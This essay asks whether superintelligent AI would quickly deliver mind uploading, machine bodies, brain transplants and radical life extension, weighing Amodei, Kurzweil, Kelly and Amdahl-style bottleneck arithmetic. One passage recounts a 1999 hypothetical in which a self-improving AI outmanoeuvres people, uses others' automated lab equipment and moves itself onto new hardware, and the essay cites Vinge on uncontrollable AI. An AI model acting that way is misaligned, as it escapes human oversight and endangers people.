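# Would superintelligent AI soon bring mind uploading, cyborg bodies and radical life extension?

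## What is being predicted, and what would count as quick?

Some people who build or write about AI expect that machines better at science than any human would soon change what humans physically are. The changes they expect include copying a mind into a computer, replacing most of the body with machinery, moving a brain into a new body, and living well past 120 years, roughly the longest anyone has lived so far. In its simplest form, the prediction is that AI will overtake human researchers, go on to improve itself, and then finish within a few years (some say months) research that would have taken people a century or longer.

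The idea predates today's AI companies. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build better successors. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) took Good's argument almost to its limit. He thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive in the next century, and he asked what the world would look like a day or two after the first superhuman mind appeared.

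Dario Amodei makes a calmer forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He doesn't think it will transform the world in seconds or days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run. The results he lists include a human lifespan of about 150 years but not mind uploading, which he thinks is almost certainly possible in principle but likely to take more than ten years even with AI's help. Amodei has an interest in the matter because he runs Anthropic, which sells AI. He has also worked in biology and neuroscience, and he calls his figures guesses.

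Vinge and Amodei both count as believers in the prediction, but they disagree about whether to measure the time in days or years. Some of this is real disagreement about the world, but a good part comes from what each man assumes at the start, which technology he is discussing, and when he would consider it achieved, all of which can be specified in advance.

### The AI at the start of the clock

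An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Each improved system does better research, so the next one arrives sooner and is better again. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from GovAI, an AI policy research institute, roughly defines the speed as years of AI progress in months or less.

Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much better AI software gets each time the total research behind it doubles. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) calls this the returns to software research. Suppose AI does all of that research. If doubling the accumulated research more than doubles the software's quality, each doubling of quality comes sooner than the last, and progress accelerates. If it less than doubles the quality, the AI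 still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, defines an intelligence explosion as the rapid climb to superintelligence. But a rapid climb could stall before reaching that level, and superintelligence could also arrive gradually. The level AI reaches matters more to what happens to human brains and bodies than the route it takes.

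Amodei's timeline starts at a lower level of AI, which he calls powerful AI. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can do whatever a person can do at a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory staff or robots. Much of its strength comes from running as millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed.

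Vinge had already called a mind "weakly" superhuman if it was like a human mind but ran much faster. He suspected that "strong" superhumanity, meaning a better kind of mind, would be something different, and he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would add up to a single human insight. Powerful AI is mostly superhuman in the weak sense. Each copy outperforms the best humans, but powerful AI's advantage over a whole scientific field comes chiefly from the number of copies and their speed.

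That lets forecasters estimate, as Amodei does, what human scientists would achieve unaided in another hundred years, and assume that with AI it would take ten. At that rate, a technology 300 years away at the human pace would arrive in 30. Forecasters have no similar rate for superintelligence. It might find a way to upload a brain that human researchers wouldn't have found in a thousand years, or it might be held up by the same slow experiments as everyone else. So an estimate based on powerful AI is easier to defend, but may well be too cautious for superintelligence. Much of the argument is about how much too cautious it is, which is hard to say.

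By November 2026 AI was speeding up AI research, but nobody had shown a self-sustaining explosion. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if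 the acceleration compounds, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### The four technologies

The easiest way to tell the four apart is to ask what happens to the brain.

Mind uploading would mean recording a particular person's brain in enough detail to build a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the brain's workings closely enough to behave as it would. Amodei describes the aim as capturing both the pattern and the dynamics of a brain. The dynamics matter because a working emulation has to keep learning, forgetting and changing its mind, which a static map of the wiring cannot do. The emulation would not need the person's biological body and might instead control a robot or live in a simulated world. Whether it would be the same person or only a very good copy is a philosophical question that faster research would not obviously settle.

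The cyborg body in this prediction keeps the living brain and replaces everything else with machinery. Machines would supply the brain with oxygen, sugar and hormones and carry off its waste. A brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both, would connect the brain to artificial eyes and limbs. People who have pacemakers, artificial joints or powered hands are already cyborgs in a looser sense.

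Brain transplantation also keeps the living brain, but moves it into another biological body. The name is slightly misleading, because the patient presumably goes with the brain and receives a new body, rather than receiving an organ as in an ordinary transplant. The body would have to come from a donor whose own brain has died, or be grown.

Neither a machine body nor a new biological one makes the brain much younger. Someone who gets either at eighty would still have an eighty-year-old brain, vulnerable to dementia and stroke. A new circulatory system might help the brain somewhat, but anyone hoping to live several more centuries this way would also need treatments for brain ageing.

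Radical life extension keeps the original body, brain included, and lengthens healthy life well beyond the present maximum of about 120 years. It would probably take a series of treatments over many years, so there would be no single moment when it worked. Amodei points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, and he presents a lifespan of 150 as a continuation of that trend. But he concedes that the earlier gain came mainly from preventing early deaths, mostly of children, and that slowing ageing will take different methods. The earlier gain allowed far more people to reach old age, whereas an average lifespan of 150 would exceed the longest any human has yet lived.

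### When the job is done

"Uploading within eight years" could mean a first success with one volunteer in a laboratory, a procedure safe enough for a careful doctor to recommend to ordinary patients, or a service that most people can have if they want it. Many years can pass between these stages.

Heart transplantation is a good example. In December 1967 Christiaan Barnard, a surgeon in Cape Town, gave a 53-year-old grocer named Louis Washkansky the heart of a young woman who had died after a road accident. The new heart worked, but Washkansky died of pneumonia eighteen days later because the drugs that kept his immune system from attacking the heart also left him open to infection. Surgeons around the world repeated the operation about a hundred times in the following year. Most of their patients died within months, and most hospitals stopped performing it.

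Surgeons could already transplant hearts, but they had no way to restrain the immune system without crippling it. Ciclosporin, a drug that chemists had found in a soil fungus, went a long way towards solving that problem. American regulators approved it in 1983, and heart transplantation became routine over the rest of that decade. It took about sixteen years to get from the first success to a procedure that made sense for an ordinary patient, and the drug it depended on came from outside surgery. Transplants are still not widely available, because far more people need hearts than there are donor hearts.

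A superintelligent AI might have found ciclosporin sooner, but it would have needed other means to produce more donor hearts. The same applies to the four technologies, since the obstacles to a single heroic attempt on a willing volunteer usually differ from the obstacles to the thousandth treatment or the hundred-millionth. Amodei accepts something similar for infectious disease. He expects prevention and treatment for nearly all of it within his window, but says that eradication everywhere, rather than only in some places, depends on poverty and inequality.

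For the four technologies, the nearer finishing lines look roughly like this.

| Technology | First success | Safe enough for ordinary patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | One person's emulation runs, and people who knew that person recognise the memories and character | Uploads seldom go wrong, and tests catch the ones that do |
| Cyborg body | One brain stays alive, awake and able to communicate for months in a mechanical body | Patients live for years in a condition they prefer to the alternatives |
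| Brain transplantation | One patient wakes in a new body and can feel and move it | Most patients survive for years and regain most movement and sensation |
| Radical life extension | A trial shows ageing in people slowing by enough to imply healthy lives well past 120 | Healthy adults can take the treatment with little risk of serious harm |

Wide availability means the same in every row: most people who want the technology can get it.

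For life extension, a trial that measures the rate of ageing is a fairer test than waiting for a treated person to reach 130 in good health. Someone who starts treatment at sixty would need another seventy years to reach that age, so the answer would be "decades" whatever the AI did. The difficulty with using a trial is knowing whether its measurement tracks how long people will live.

### What "quick" means, and on what conditions

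"Soon" could mean three rough speeds. The fastest is months, with the technology following the AI within a year or so. This is close to Vinge's picture, and Amodei doubts it even for biology in general. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because too many experiments would have to go right at the first attempt. The second speed is anything under ten years, which is Amodei's own window and probably what most people mean by "soon". The slowest is decades. In that case the prediction in its usual form would be wrong, though the AI could still have saved centuries.

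All of these count from the day the AI exists, but forecasts sometimes use a different starting point. Amodei mostly speaks of 5 to 10 years after powerful AI, but at one point he says 7 to 12 years from the time of writing, which assumes the AI is about two years away. In a footnote to his January 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he adds that many of the social consequences of powerful AI may come a few years after the technology itself. Someone who combines dates from several forecasts can easily count the same delay twice or leave it out.

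The prediction also rests on conditions that have nothing to do with biology. The AI has to exist, which is uncertain. It also has to work on these problems, which requires an AI that does what people ask and owners who choose to use it on uploading or ageing rather than on weapons, trading or building more AI. Good added a similar proviso in 1965, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge thought this hopeless, since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, and he listed human extinction among the possible results. Amodei is more hopeful, but his hopes also depend on an AI that people can trust not to kill them and that works on their behalf. If these conditions aren't met, it hardly matters how quickly an AI could have cured ageing.

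People must also live long enough to benefit, so how soon the technology must arrive depends on their age. A thirty-year-old can wait for decades. An American aged eighty has, on average, another eight or nine years, so even a first success within ten years might come too late, and a safe procedure very probably would. Partial progress on ageing would help, because a treatment that adds ten healthy years lets its users wait ten years longer for the next advance. With enough such progress, remaining life expectancy would grow by more than a year each year, a point enthusiasts call longevity escape velocity. Amodei thinks a lifespan of 150 might be enough to get most people now alive to that point, but adds that nothing guarantees it is biologically possible.

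## Why might superhuman research ability bring these technologies soon?

People who expect uploading or centuries of life soon after superintelligence usually give the reasons piecemeal. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

1. Mind uploading, machine bodies, brain transplants and radical life extension are physically possible.
2. What people lack is mainly knowledge and good designs.
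3. Superintelligence would supply both far faster than people can, because it would think faster, run as many copies and think better.
4. The physical work left over, such as experiments, construction and testing, is short.
5. So the technologies arrive soon after superintelligence does.

The first premise is the best supported. Brains are made of ordinary matter, and no known law of physics stops a machine from doing what they do. Bowhead whales, which are mammals, can live more than 200 years. Brain transplants have no natural precedent, but surgeons already transplant most other major organs.

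If superintelligence exists, the case that it would do research quickly is fairly strong. A million copies of a good scientist, each working at ten times human speed, would do as much thinking in a year as ten million such scientists at human speed. A superintelligence would also think better than those scientists. Nobody can quantify the effect of that in the same way, but it is very unlikely to slow the research.

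The claim that people mainly lack knowledge is harder to judge. The fungus that makes ciclosporin was in the soil long before anyone transplanted a heart, and surgeons lacked only the knowledge that the drug could help prevent organ rejection. A superintelligence could very quickly work out any knowledge that is already implicit in published results, but the rest requires new experiments, and it would still have to wait for cells to grow and animals to age.

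So the weakest premise is that the physical work would be short. That depends on cells, machines and patients, and doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence. An AI thinking at 100 times human speed could do nearly four years' worth of human thinking during a two-week cell culture. It could use that time to plan a better follow-up, but it couldn't get the result early.

### From Good to Kurzweil

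The third premise goes back to Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought someone would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good's reasoning works best when the product is another design, such as a computer program. An artificial kidney has to be built after it is designed, and then it has to keep a patient alive for years. Good's remark about the last invention covers kidneys as well as programs, but his argument doesn't include the time it takes to make and test a kidney.

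Vinge gave a reason why this time might shrink. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die with it. People can imagine the outcome first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. He argued that a superhuman mind would run such simulations much faster still. In a second version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that in the best case immortality would be achievable, or at least a life as long as the universe could be made to last.

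If simulation can replace most experiments, the physical work will take little time. But simulations need accurate models. Natural selection can eliminate animals vulnerable to a poison without any theory of the liver, but predicting a new drug's effect without giving it to an animal requires a very good one. Vinge's comparison shows how useful foresight is to a mind that has the right model, but not how long it takes to develop that model.

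In January 1999, Billy Brown and Anders Sandberg debated how quickly a superintelligent AI could produce new technology, in a thread called *Paths to Uploading* on a futurist mailing list. Brown described a scenario in which an AI that could improve itself became superintelligent within days. It would then invent a general-purpose assembler (a machine that builds almost anything from small parts), make one with somebody's automated laboratory equipment, and move itself onto better hardware within hours. Sandberg replied that the scenario relied on many unstated assumptions. He asked why it would take days rather than milliseconds or centuries, where the AI would get the skills to invent whatever it needed, and how many laboratories had equipment that anyone could operate over the internet. He added that even if AI produced a new drug against cancer or Alzheimer's every minute, a company would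 need years of testing, more likely a decade, before it could sell one.

Brown answered by listing his conditions, and conceded that the scenario was neither inevitable nor the most likely one. His conditions are about how an AI might become superintelligent and outmanoeuvre people, not how long it takes to build or test anything. He wrote that once the AI is clever enough, any human skill is trivial to it and won't take long to invent "if it has the necessary data". For brains and bodies, getting that data could be most of the work.

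The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached similar conclusions by extrapolating the exponential growth of computing power and expecting biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology to follow similar curves. His forecast therefore doesn't depend on a single machine doing all the research. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029, called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading, and expected human and machine intelligence to merge on a vast scale by 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept the 2029 and 2045 dates. He also expected tiny robots to link people's brains to computers in the 2030s, and the most diligent and best-informed people to reach longevity escape velocity around 2030.

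Those dates are still in the future, but some of Kurzweil's earlier ones have passed. Thirty-four volunteers checked 105 predictions for 2019 from his 1999 book. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on the rest. The failures included telephone calls that routinely project a lifelike image of the other person, and convincing artificial touch over the whole body. His predictions for 2009 were considerably more accurate.

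Kurzweil's predictions about tools for studying the brain have fared no better so far. He expected swarms of tiny robots to explore it in unprecedented detail, but the physicist Sidney Perkowitz, writing in Nautilus in 2022, judged that scientists were nowhere near that technology. Yet Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI once seemed wild to many people and came to look almost cautious. By 2024, Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

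It seems quite possible, then, to be roughly right about AI and wrong by decades about technologies that change the body. Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 count against his assumption that physical technologies keep pace with computing. They don't settle what would happen after superintelligence, because it didn't exist in 2019.

The boldest claim about uploading is that advanced AI could quickly develop technologies like whole brain emulation. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, made it in one sentence of *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023). He was replying to *We have to Upgrade*, a March 2023 post on the internet forum LessWrong in which the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb argued that people must enhance their own minds to have a good future alongside AI. McCaleb guessed that this would take about 15 years and that humans had about six years of control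 left. Shulman answered that the enhancements on offer wouldn't let people keep up for more than a few weeks or months. He didn't say how quickly AI could develop emulation, or by what steps, so his claim is little more than an informed opinion.

Another commenter in the *We have to Upgrade* thread gave McCaleb's 15-year timeline essentially no chance. Even if a method already worked in chimpanzees, the commenter thought, it would take about that long to adapt it for people, get it past ethical review and test it. The commenter thought radical breakthroughs might shorten the whole project to 30 years, but expected that in nearly all futures where this happened, superintelligence would already have arrived and not killed everyone.

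### Is knowledge really what is missing?

If superhuman AI arrives soon, that might not be a sign that other futuristic technologies are close, because AI may simply be easier to develop.

A human brain weighs about three pounds and uses much less than 100 watts, and evolution never selected it for calculus or programming. Engineers trying to beat it can use far more energy and material, and any design that works. They have already made a lot of progress without copying real neurons in any detail.

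A brain emulation has to reproduce what one particular brain does, including any quirks of its neurons that affect thought and memory. Those quirks evolved because they were easy for cells, and they may be very hard to imitate on a computer. AI designers don't have to reproduce them, so an artificial neuron that works well in an AI can be far simpler than a faithful model of a living one. People might therefore build a mind much better than a human's long before they can copy a human mind.

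Life extension has a similar problem. The bowhead whale shows that a mammal can live for two centuries, but it doesn't show that any treatment could make an existing person live that long. The genetic differences behind the whale's long life are probably numerous, and they are in every cell from conception. A doctor treating a sixty-year-old has to work on a body that is already built, and drugs or other treatments that don't change the genes may not be enough.

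This is a good objection to anyone who reasons that because AI came quickly, the rest will too. It is weaker against the numbered argument, in which AI is the workforce and the remaining problems need not be as easy as AI was. A superintelligence should be good at solving problems too intricate for human scientists. The objection also has less force against machine bodies, which don't have to copy nature. An artificial heart, for example, can be any pump that the patient's blood tolerates. The objection has most force against uploading and against making old people young, which both start from a particular brain or body with its own history.

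### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei estimates that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". None of the writers above estimates how much faster research would go.

He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing, CRISPR (a technique for editing genes) and optogenetics (which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it). He thinks nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from discoveries like these, so further progress would depend largely on how fast AI could make them.

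Amodei thinks AI could speed up major discoveries at least tenfold. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier if someone had made the connection, or if other scientists had supported a promising idea. Successful projects often begin as cheap sidelines, so he doubts that a lack of money holds them back. Many, perhaps most, of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so millions of AI copies could pursue a large number at once.

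Some of this evidence points less clearly to talent than he suggests. A scientist with one famous discovery gets more money, better equipment and stronger students, which alone would make a second discovery more likely. Hindsight also makes it much easier to see that an idea was available. But his general point is reasonable, since biology does seem to contain useful connections that nobody has read and remembered enough to make.

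At ten discoveries a year instead of one, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 discoveries, as many as people would have made in 50 to 100 years. That would amount to 50 to 100 years of progress only if the rest of biology sped up as much as the discoveries. If discoveries account for just half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, biology as a whole would move about five and a half times faster, and 5 to 10 years would bring roughly 28 to 55 years of progress. That would still be extraordinary, but a technology 80 years away at the human pace would not arrive within 10 years.

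Amodei finds a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years easier to believe than a hundred years in one, even though the first requires at least as much progress per year. He objects to the short deadline, because researchers have to go through a certain number of rounds of experiments to learn things that nobody can deduce. A project that needs five six-month rounds, each designed from the results of the last, will take two and a half years whether one mind or a billion are working on it. But a thousand independent projects of that kind could run in parallel and finish in the same two and a half years.

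A great deal of progress could therefore arrive together after an unavoidable wait. This would help a lot with curing hundreds of separate diseases, because work on each cure can go ahead without the others. It would help much less with a single goal that needs a long chain of discoveries, each building on the last, and uploading may well be like that.

### Would a cleverer AI go faster?

One LessWrong commenter on Amodei's essay objected that Amodei seemed to imagine AI becoming slightly better than the best humans and then staying at that level for 5 to 10 years. The commenter saw no argument in the essay for such a stop, and expected AI to become radically smarter, faster and more numerous.

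Another participant pointed to a footnote in which Amodei had already answered the question. Amodei expects powerful AI to build still more powerful AI, probably quite soon. But he thinks the effect on the rest of science will be smaller than people imagine, because each further gain in intelligence helps less once something else limits how fast research can go. For example, a smarter scientist may plan a better next experiment on aging in mice, but will still have to wait just as long for the mice to grow old.

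The participant who cited the footnote wasn't persuaded. They argued that AI would put many times more thought into each obstacle than all of civilisation has put into any subject, so it is hard to be confident that AI wouldn't find a way round. Another commenter argued that capable robots alone could make experiments at least ten times faster than relying on people to carry them out.

Amodei partly agrees with this. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that, given time, intelligence will increasingly find ways around its limits, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. His argument for diminishing returns is therefore more convincing for the first few years than for the decades after. His critics have a good case that nobody can rule out shortcuts, but a shortcut might take two years to find and build, or thirty. Given this dispute, progress could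 be faster or slower than Amodei expects, but there is no good way to replace his estimate with a faster one.

### How long "possible" took for gene editing

One of Amodei's examples helps to test whether technologies that are possible could also arrive soon. He writes that people had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a natural part of bacteria's defences, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. On this account, most of the tool already existed in nature, but researchers lacked the idea of using it this way.

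In 1987, researchers in Osaka found unusual repeated sequences in the DNA of a gut bacterium but did not know their purpose. Biologists did not notice until 2005 that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. They could make the match because laboratories had by then sequenced many more bacteria and viruses. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that bacteria use these sequences to resist infection. In 2012, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that they could direct a protein from this defence system to cut DNA wherever they chose.

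A superintelligent biologist in 1987 would surely have reached the same result sooner. It might have suspected a defence system from the start and ordered sequencing to check. But it would still have needed the sequences, and sequencing machines were slow then, so some of those 25 years were spent gathering data rather than waiting for an idea.

An experiment in 2012 supplied the missing idea. Doctors gave the first patients a CRISPR treatment for inherited blood disorders in 2019, and British and American regulators approved it in late 2023, 11 years after that experiment. If better thinking had eliminated the 25 years before the experiment but not shortened the rest, getting from the first sighting of CRISPR to an approved treatment would have taken 11 years instead of 36, which is about three times faster. To make it ten times faster, AI would also have had to cut those last 11 years to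 less than four, which superintelligence might have managed. But this was a favourable case, because doctors can take blood-forming cells out of a patient, edit them in a laboratory, check them and put them back, which they cannot do with a brain.

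## How far can better thinking replace experiments and waiting?

A superintelligence could have removed most of the wait for ideas in the development of CRISPR. People have long disagreed about how much it could reduce the other delays, which come from gathering data, running experiments and testing treatments.

### Kelly and Anissimov on "thinkism"

In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, coined "thinkism" as a rude name for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

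Kelly argued that nobody, however clever, could work out how cells age just by reading every published paper and thinking, because the papers don't contain the answer. Finding it takes many experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Similarly, he said, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He accepted that computer simulations of cells could run very fast, but said someone would still have to check them against real cells, which still take their natural time to grow and age.

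This is a good argument against a cure for ageing within a day or a month. Kelly also used it to tell his readers that they needn't worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes, which doesn't follow. He never estimated how many experiments a cure would need or how long each would take, and he agreed that AI would speed up science. The cure could still arrive eight years after the AI, even if everything he wrote about cells and colliders is true.

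Michael Anissimov, a futurist writer, replied a few years later in *Think Twice*. His main claims were that a better mind needs less data to reach a conclusion and that experiments can go faster.

To support the claim about data, Anissimov collected cases in which people had everything they needed and still missed the idea. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could all have made hot-air balloons, but the first well-documented flight was in 1783. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a set of about thirty bronze gears that showed the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. Nothing as complex followed for some 1,400 years. Anissimov also described a study in which half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon made of only 42 coloured squares. He suggested that scientific breakthroughs, too, might need far less information than people assume.

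The portrait supports his view less than he thought. People can recognise Napoleon from 42 squares because they have already seen thousands of faces and several pictures of Napoleon. If the squares showed a stranger, nobody could draw that person accurately from them. A mind can manage with very little new data when it already has a good model of the subject, but biologists are still missing large parts of the model for ageing.

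His second claim is stronger. He listed four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, get more out of each one, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. One laboratory machine he described tests 1,536 compounds at a time and uses only 23 billionths of a litre of each. He thought a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. Those numbers are only an illustration, but knowing which experiment to run does save a researcher a lot of time.

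Anissimov also questioned whether curing ageing requires a full understanding of the cell. Repairing damage faster than it builds up might be enough, much as a mechanic can replace rusted parts without studying the chemistry of rust. If so, Kelly had overestimated how many experiments it would take. Neither man could say by how much, and Anissimov admitted that people don't know how hard the problem would be for a superintelligence.

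### Five things that intelligence has to work with

Amodei approaches the same dispute through economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots hardly help once it has run out of planes. He suggests treating intelligence like the pilots and asking what else would limit a project if intelligence were plentiful. He lists five such factors.

One limit is how fast things happen in the outside world. To find out whether a drug causes tumours in mice after a year of treatment, a researcher has to treat mice for a year.

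Another limit is the need for data. Amodei used to work on mass spectrometry, a technique that identifies the proteins in a sample by weighing their fragments. The results are plentiful, but they often don't show which type of cell a protein came from or where in the cell it was. A clever analyst can guess some of this from other studies, but somebody has to make a better measurement to be certain.

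Amodei calls the third factor intrinsic complexity, meaning that some systems are too chaotic or random for anyone to predict far ahead. This limits what AI can predict more than what it can treat. For instance, chance damage to DNA helps determine which cell in a smoker's lung turns cancerous first. A superintelligence could estimate the smoker's risk very well but could not predict which cell it would be. It might not need to, because a drug that kills early cancer cells wherever they are would work without that information.

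People also impose limits through laws, habits and moral rules. The quickest way to test a new drug against a deadly virus would be to give volunteers the drug and then infect them, but in most cases doctors rightly refuse. Human trials take a long time mostly because of such limits, and partly because diseases take time to develop.

The last factor is physical law. Amodei gives the example that stirred pudding can't be unstirred, and some of the damage from advanced Alzheimer's disease may be irreversible in the same way. Doctors might one day grow new neurons in a damaged brain. But if the disease has destroyed the connections that held a memory, and no trace of them survives anywhere, no amount of intelligence can restore that memory.

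Physical law is the only absolute limit. Amodei expects AI to find ways round the others eventually, so the argument is about how quickly it could do so.

### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple formula shows why the slow parts of a project come to matter so much. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and suppose AI does that thinking s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

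1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. For a project that would take people 20 years, it gives these totals.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 years | 10 years | 10 years |
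| 80% | 5.6 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 95% | 2.9 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 99% | 2.2 years | 2.6 months | 2.4 months |

If thinking takes up half of a 20-year project, an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster saves only about one more year than an AI that thinks 10 times faster. Any further speedup would save almost no time. Whether thinking makes up 80% or 95% of the work matters far more, but nobody has measured that share for uploading or for research on ageing. Measuring it would be hard because scientists do much of their thinking while they wait for results.

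The formula is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that faster thinking leaves the experiments unchanged, whereas a better scientist would run different ones. The waiting time depends on the number of rounds of experiments and the length of each round. Cutting ten consecutive three-month rounds to four would shorten the wait from two and a half years to one.

In the 20-year project where thinking accounts for 80% of the time, thinking takes 16 years and waiting takes 4, perhaps as sixteen three-month rounds of experiments. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about six days, but the 4 years of waiting would remain. If it planned well enough to need only four rounds, the project would take about a year. If it also found a way to cut each round to a month, the project would take a little over four months.

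Greater intelligence mostly helps by reducing the number of rounds of experiments. More intelligent researchers can skip an experiment whose result is already implicit in the literature, design one that settles several questions at once, or run tests in parallel that people would have run in turn. Suppose there are a million possible recipes, and each round narrows the search to the best branch of those tested. A laboratory that can test ten branches at a time needs six rounds, because each round leaves a tenth of the recipes, while one that can test a thousand at a time needs two. Testing more branches at once takes a lot more equipment, and it works only if the researchers can list the possibilities beforehand. They can't list a type of cell that nobody has discovered yet, so some rounds have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however much equipment there is.

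The length of a round depends more on the method. Biologists who want a protein have usually put its gene into living cells and waited for the cells to grow. With cell-free protein synthesis, they use the cells' machinery in a test tube instead and can often measure the result the same day. Anissimov thought that people might build chemical systems that imitate a cell's processes but run faster. That could work for a single chemical pathway, but it is much harder to imagine for the decades of slow damage in a human artery. Inventing and testing such methods also takes rounds of experiments.

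### How much the unautomated work holds back the rest

Economists have a more general version of this argument. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) treats research as a large collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and asks how much faster a field would progress for the same money if AI did some of the tasks better. The answer depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

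That third quantity takes effect through the kind of average Jones uses. In an ordinary average, one enormous number can raise the result enormously. Jones thinks research behaves more like a harmonic mean, in which the smallest numbers count most. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks and both run at speed 1. If one becomes infinitely fast, the harmonic mean rises only from 1 to 2, because the other task still runs at speed 1. Amdahl's law uses the same kind of average.

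Jones assumes that about a third of research spending goes to equipment, materials and other things besides staff. Under these assumptions, if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, and people kept doing the rest, progress would be 2.25 times faster. Progress would speed up by a factor of 1.5 because the machine tasks would no longer slow research down, and by another factor of 1.5 because the money spent on them could go to the human tasks.

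That third includes microscopes, buildings and chemicals, which AI can't simply replace. If AI could take over only half of it, even infinite intelligence at those tasks would make progress just 1.44 times faster.

The gains get much bigger when AI also takes over work that people do now. If h is the fraction of today's human tasks that people would still have to do, the upper limit becomes

1 / (h × 2/3)²

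With a quarter of human tasks automated, progress can be at most 4 times faster. The limit rises to 9 times with half automated and 225 times with 90% automated. A tenfold gain, roughly what Amodei predicts, is possible only if AI takes over slightly more than half of what human researchers do. If AI took over 60%, a tenfold gain would also require machines about 100 times as productive as today's. At 80%, they would need to be only about 10 times as productive. In Jones's view, the number of kinds of research work AI can do therefore matters more than how brilliant it is at a few of them.

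The figure of 225 is generous because it assumes that every machine in the laboratory becomes infinitely productive. But the low figures don't prove that biological research will stay slow. A superintelligence that could direct robots might do nearly all the human tasks, and the machines and cells would then limit the pace of research.

There is some evidence for the harmonic mean. In earlier work, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the result for the typical field was close to a harmonic mean. That study compared people with other people, so it's only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also notes that in economics, his own field, a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better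 than they used to.

Jones's model measures progress per dollar, not per year, which is an important limitation for anyone asking about dates. Its equations assume that doubling the budget doubles progress, but while a laboratory with twice the budget can buy twice as many mice, it can't make them age twice as fast. The model may therefore be too optimistic about research that requires a long chain of experiments. It may also be too pessimistic about a field that is mainly short of money, because investors would presumably spend much more on research that had become ten times more productive.

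Jones also argues that rapid progress against most diseases of old age wouldn't extend life very far if one or two remained hard to treat, because the failure of the heart, brain, lungs or kidneys alone can be fatal. A machine body would have a similar weakness, since the brain would depend on every essential part of it.

### Does intelligence run out of things to improve?

Jones sets no limit on how productive AI can become at its own tasks. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, doubts that there is so much room for improvement. In posts from March 2026, quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, Chollet described intelligence as efficiency in turning information into results. He argued that this efficiency has a maximum, and that people are wrong to imagine intelligence can increase forever. He compared improving it to "making the ball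 rounder", since further polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

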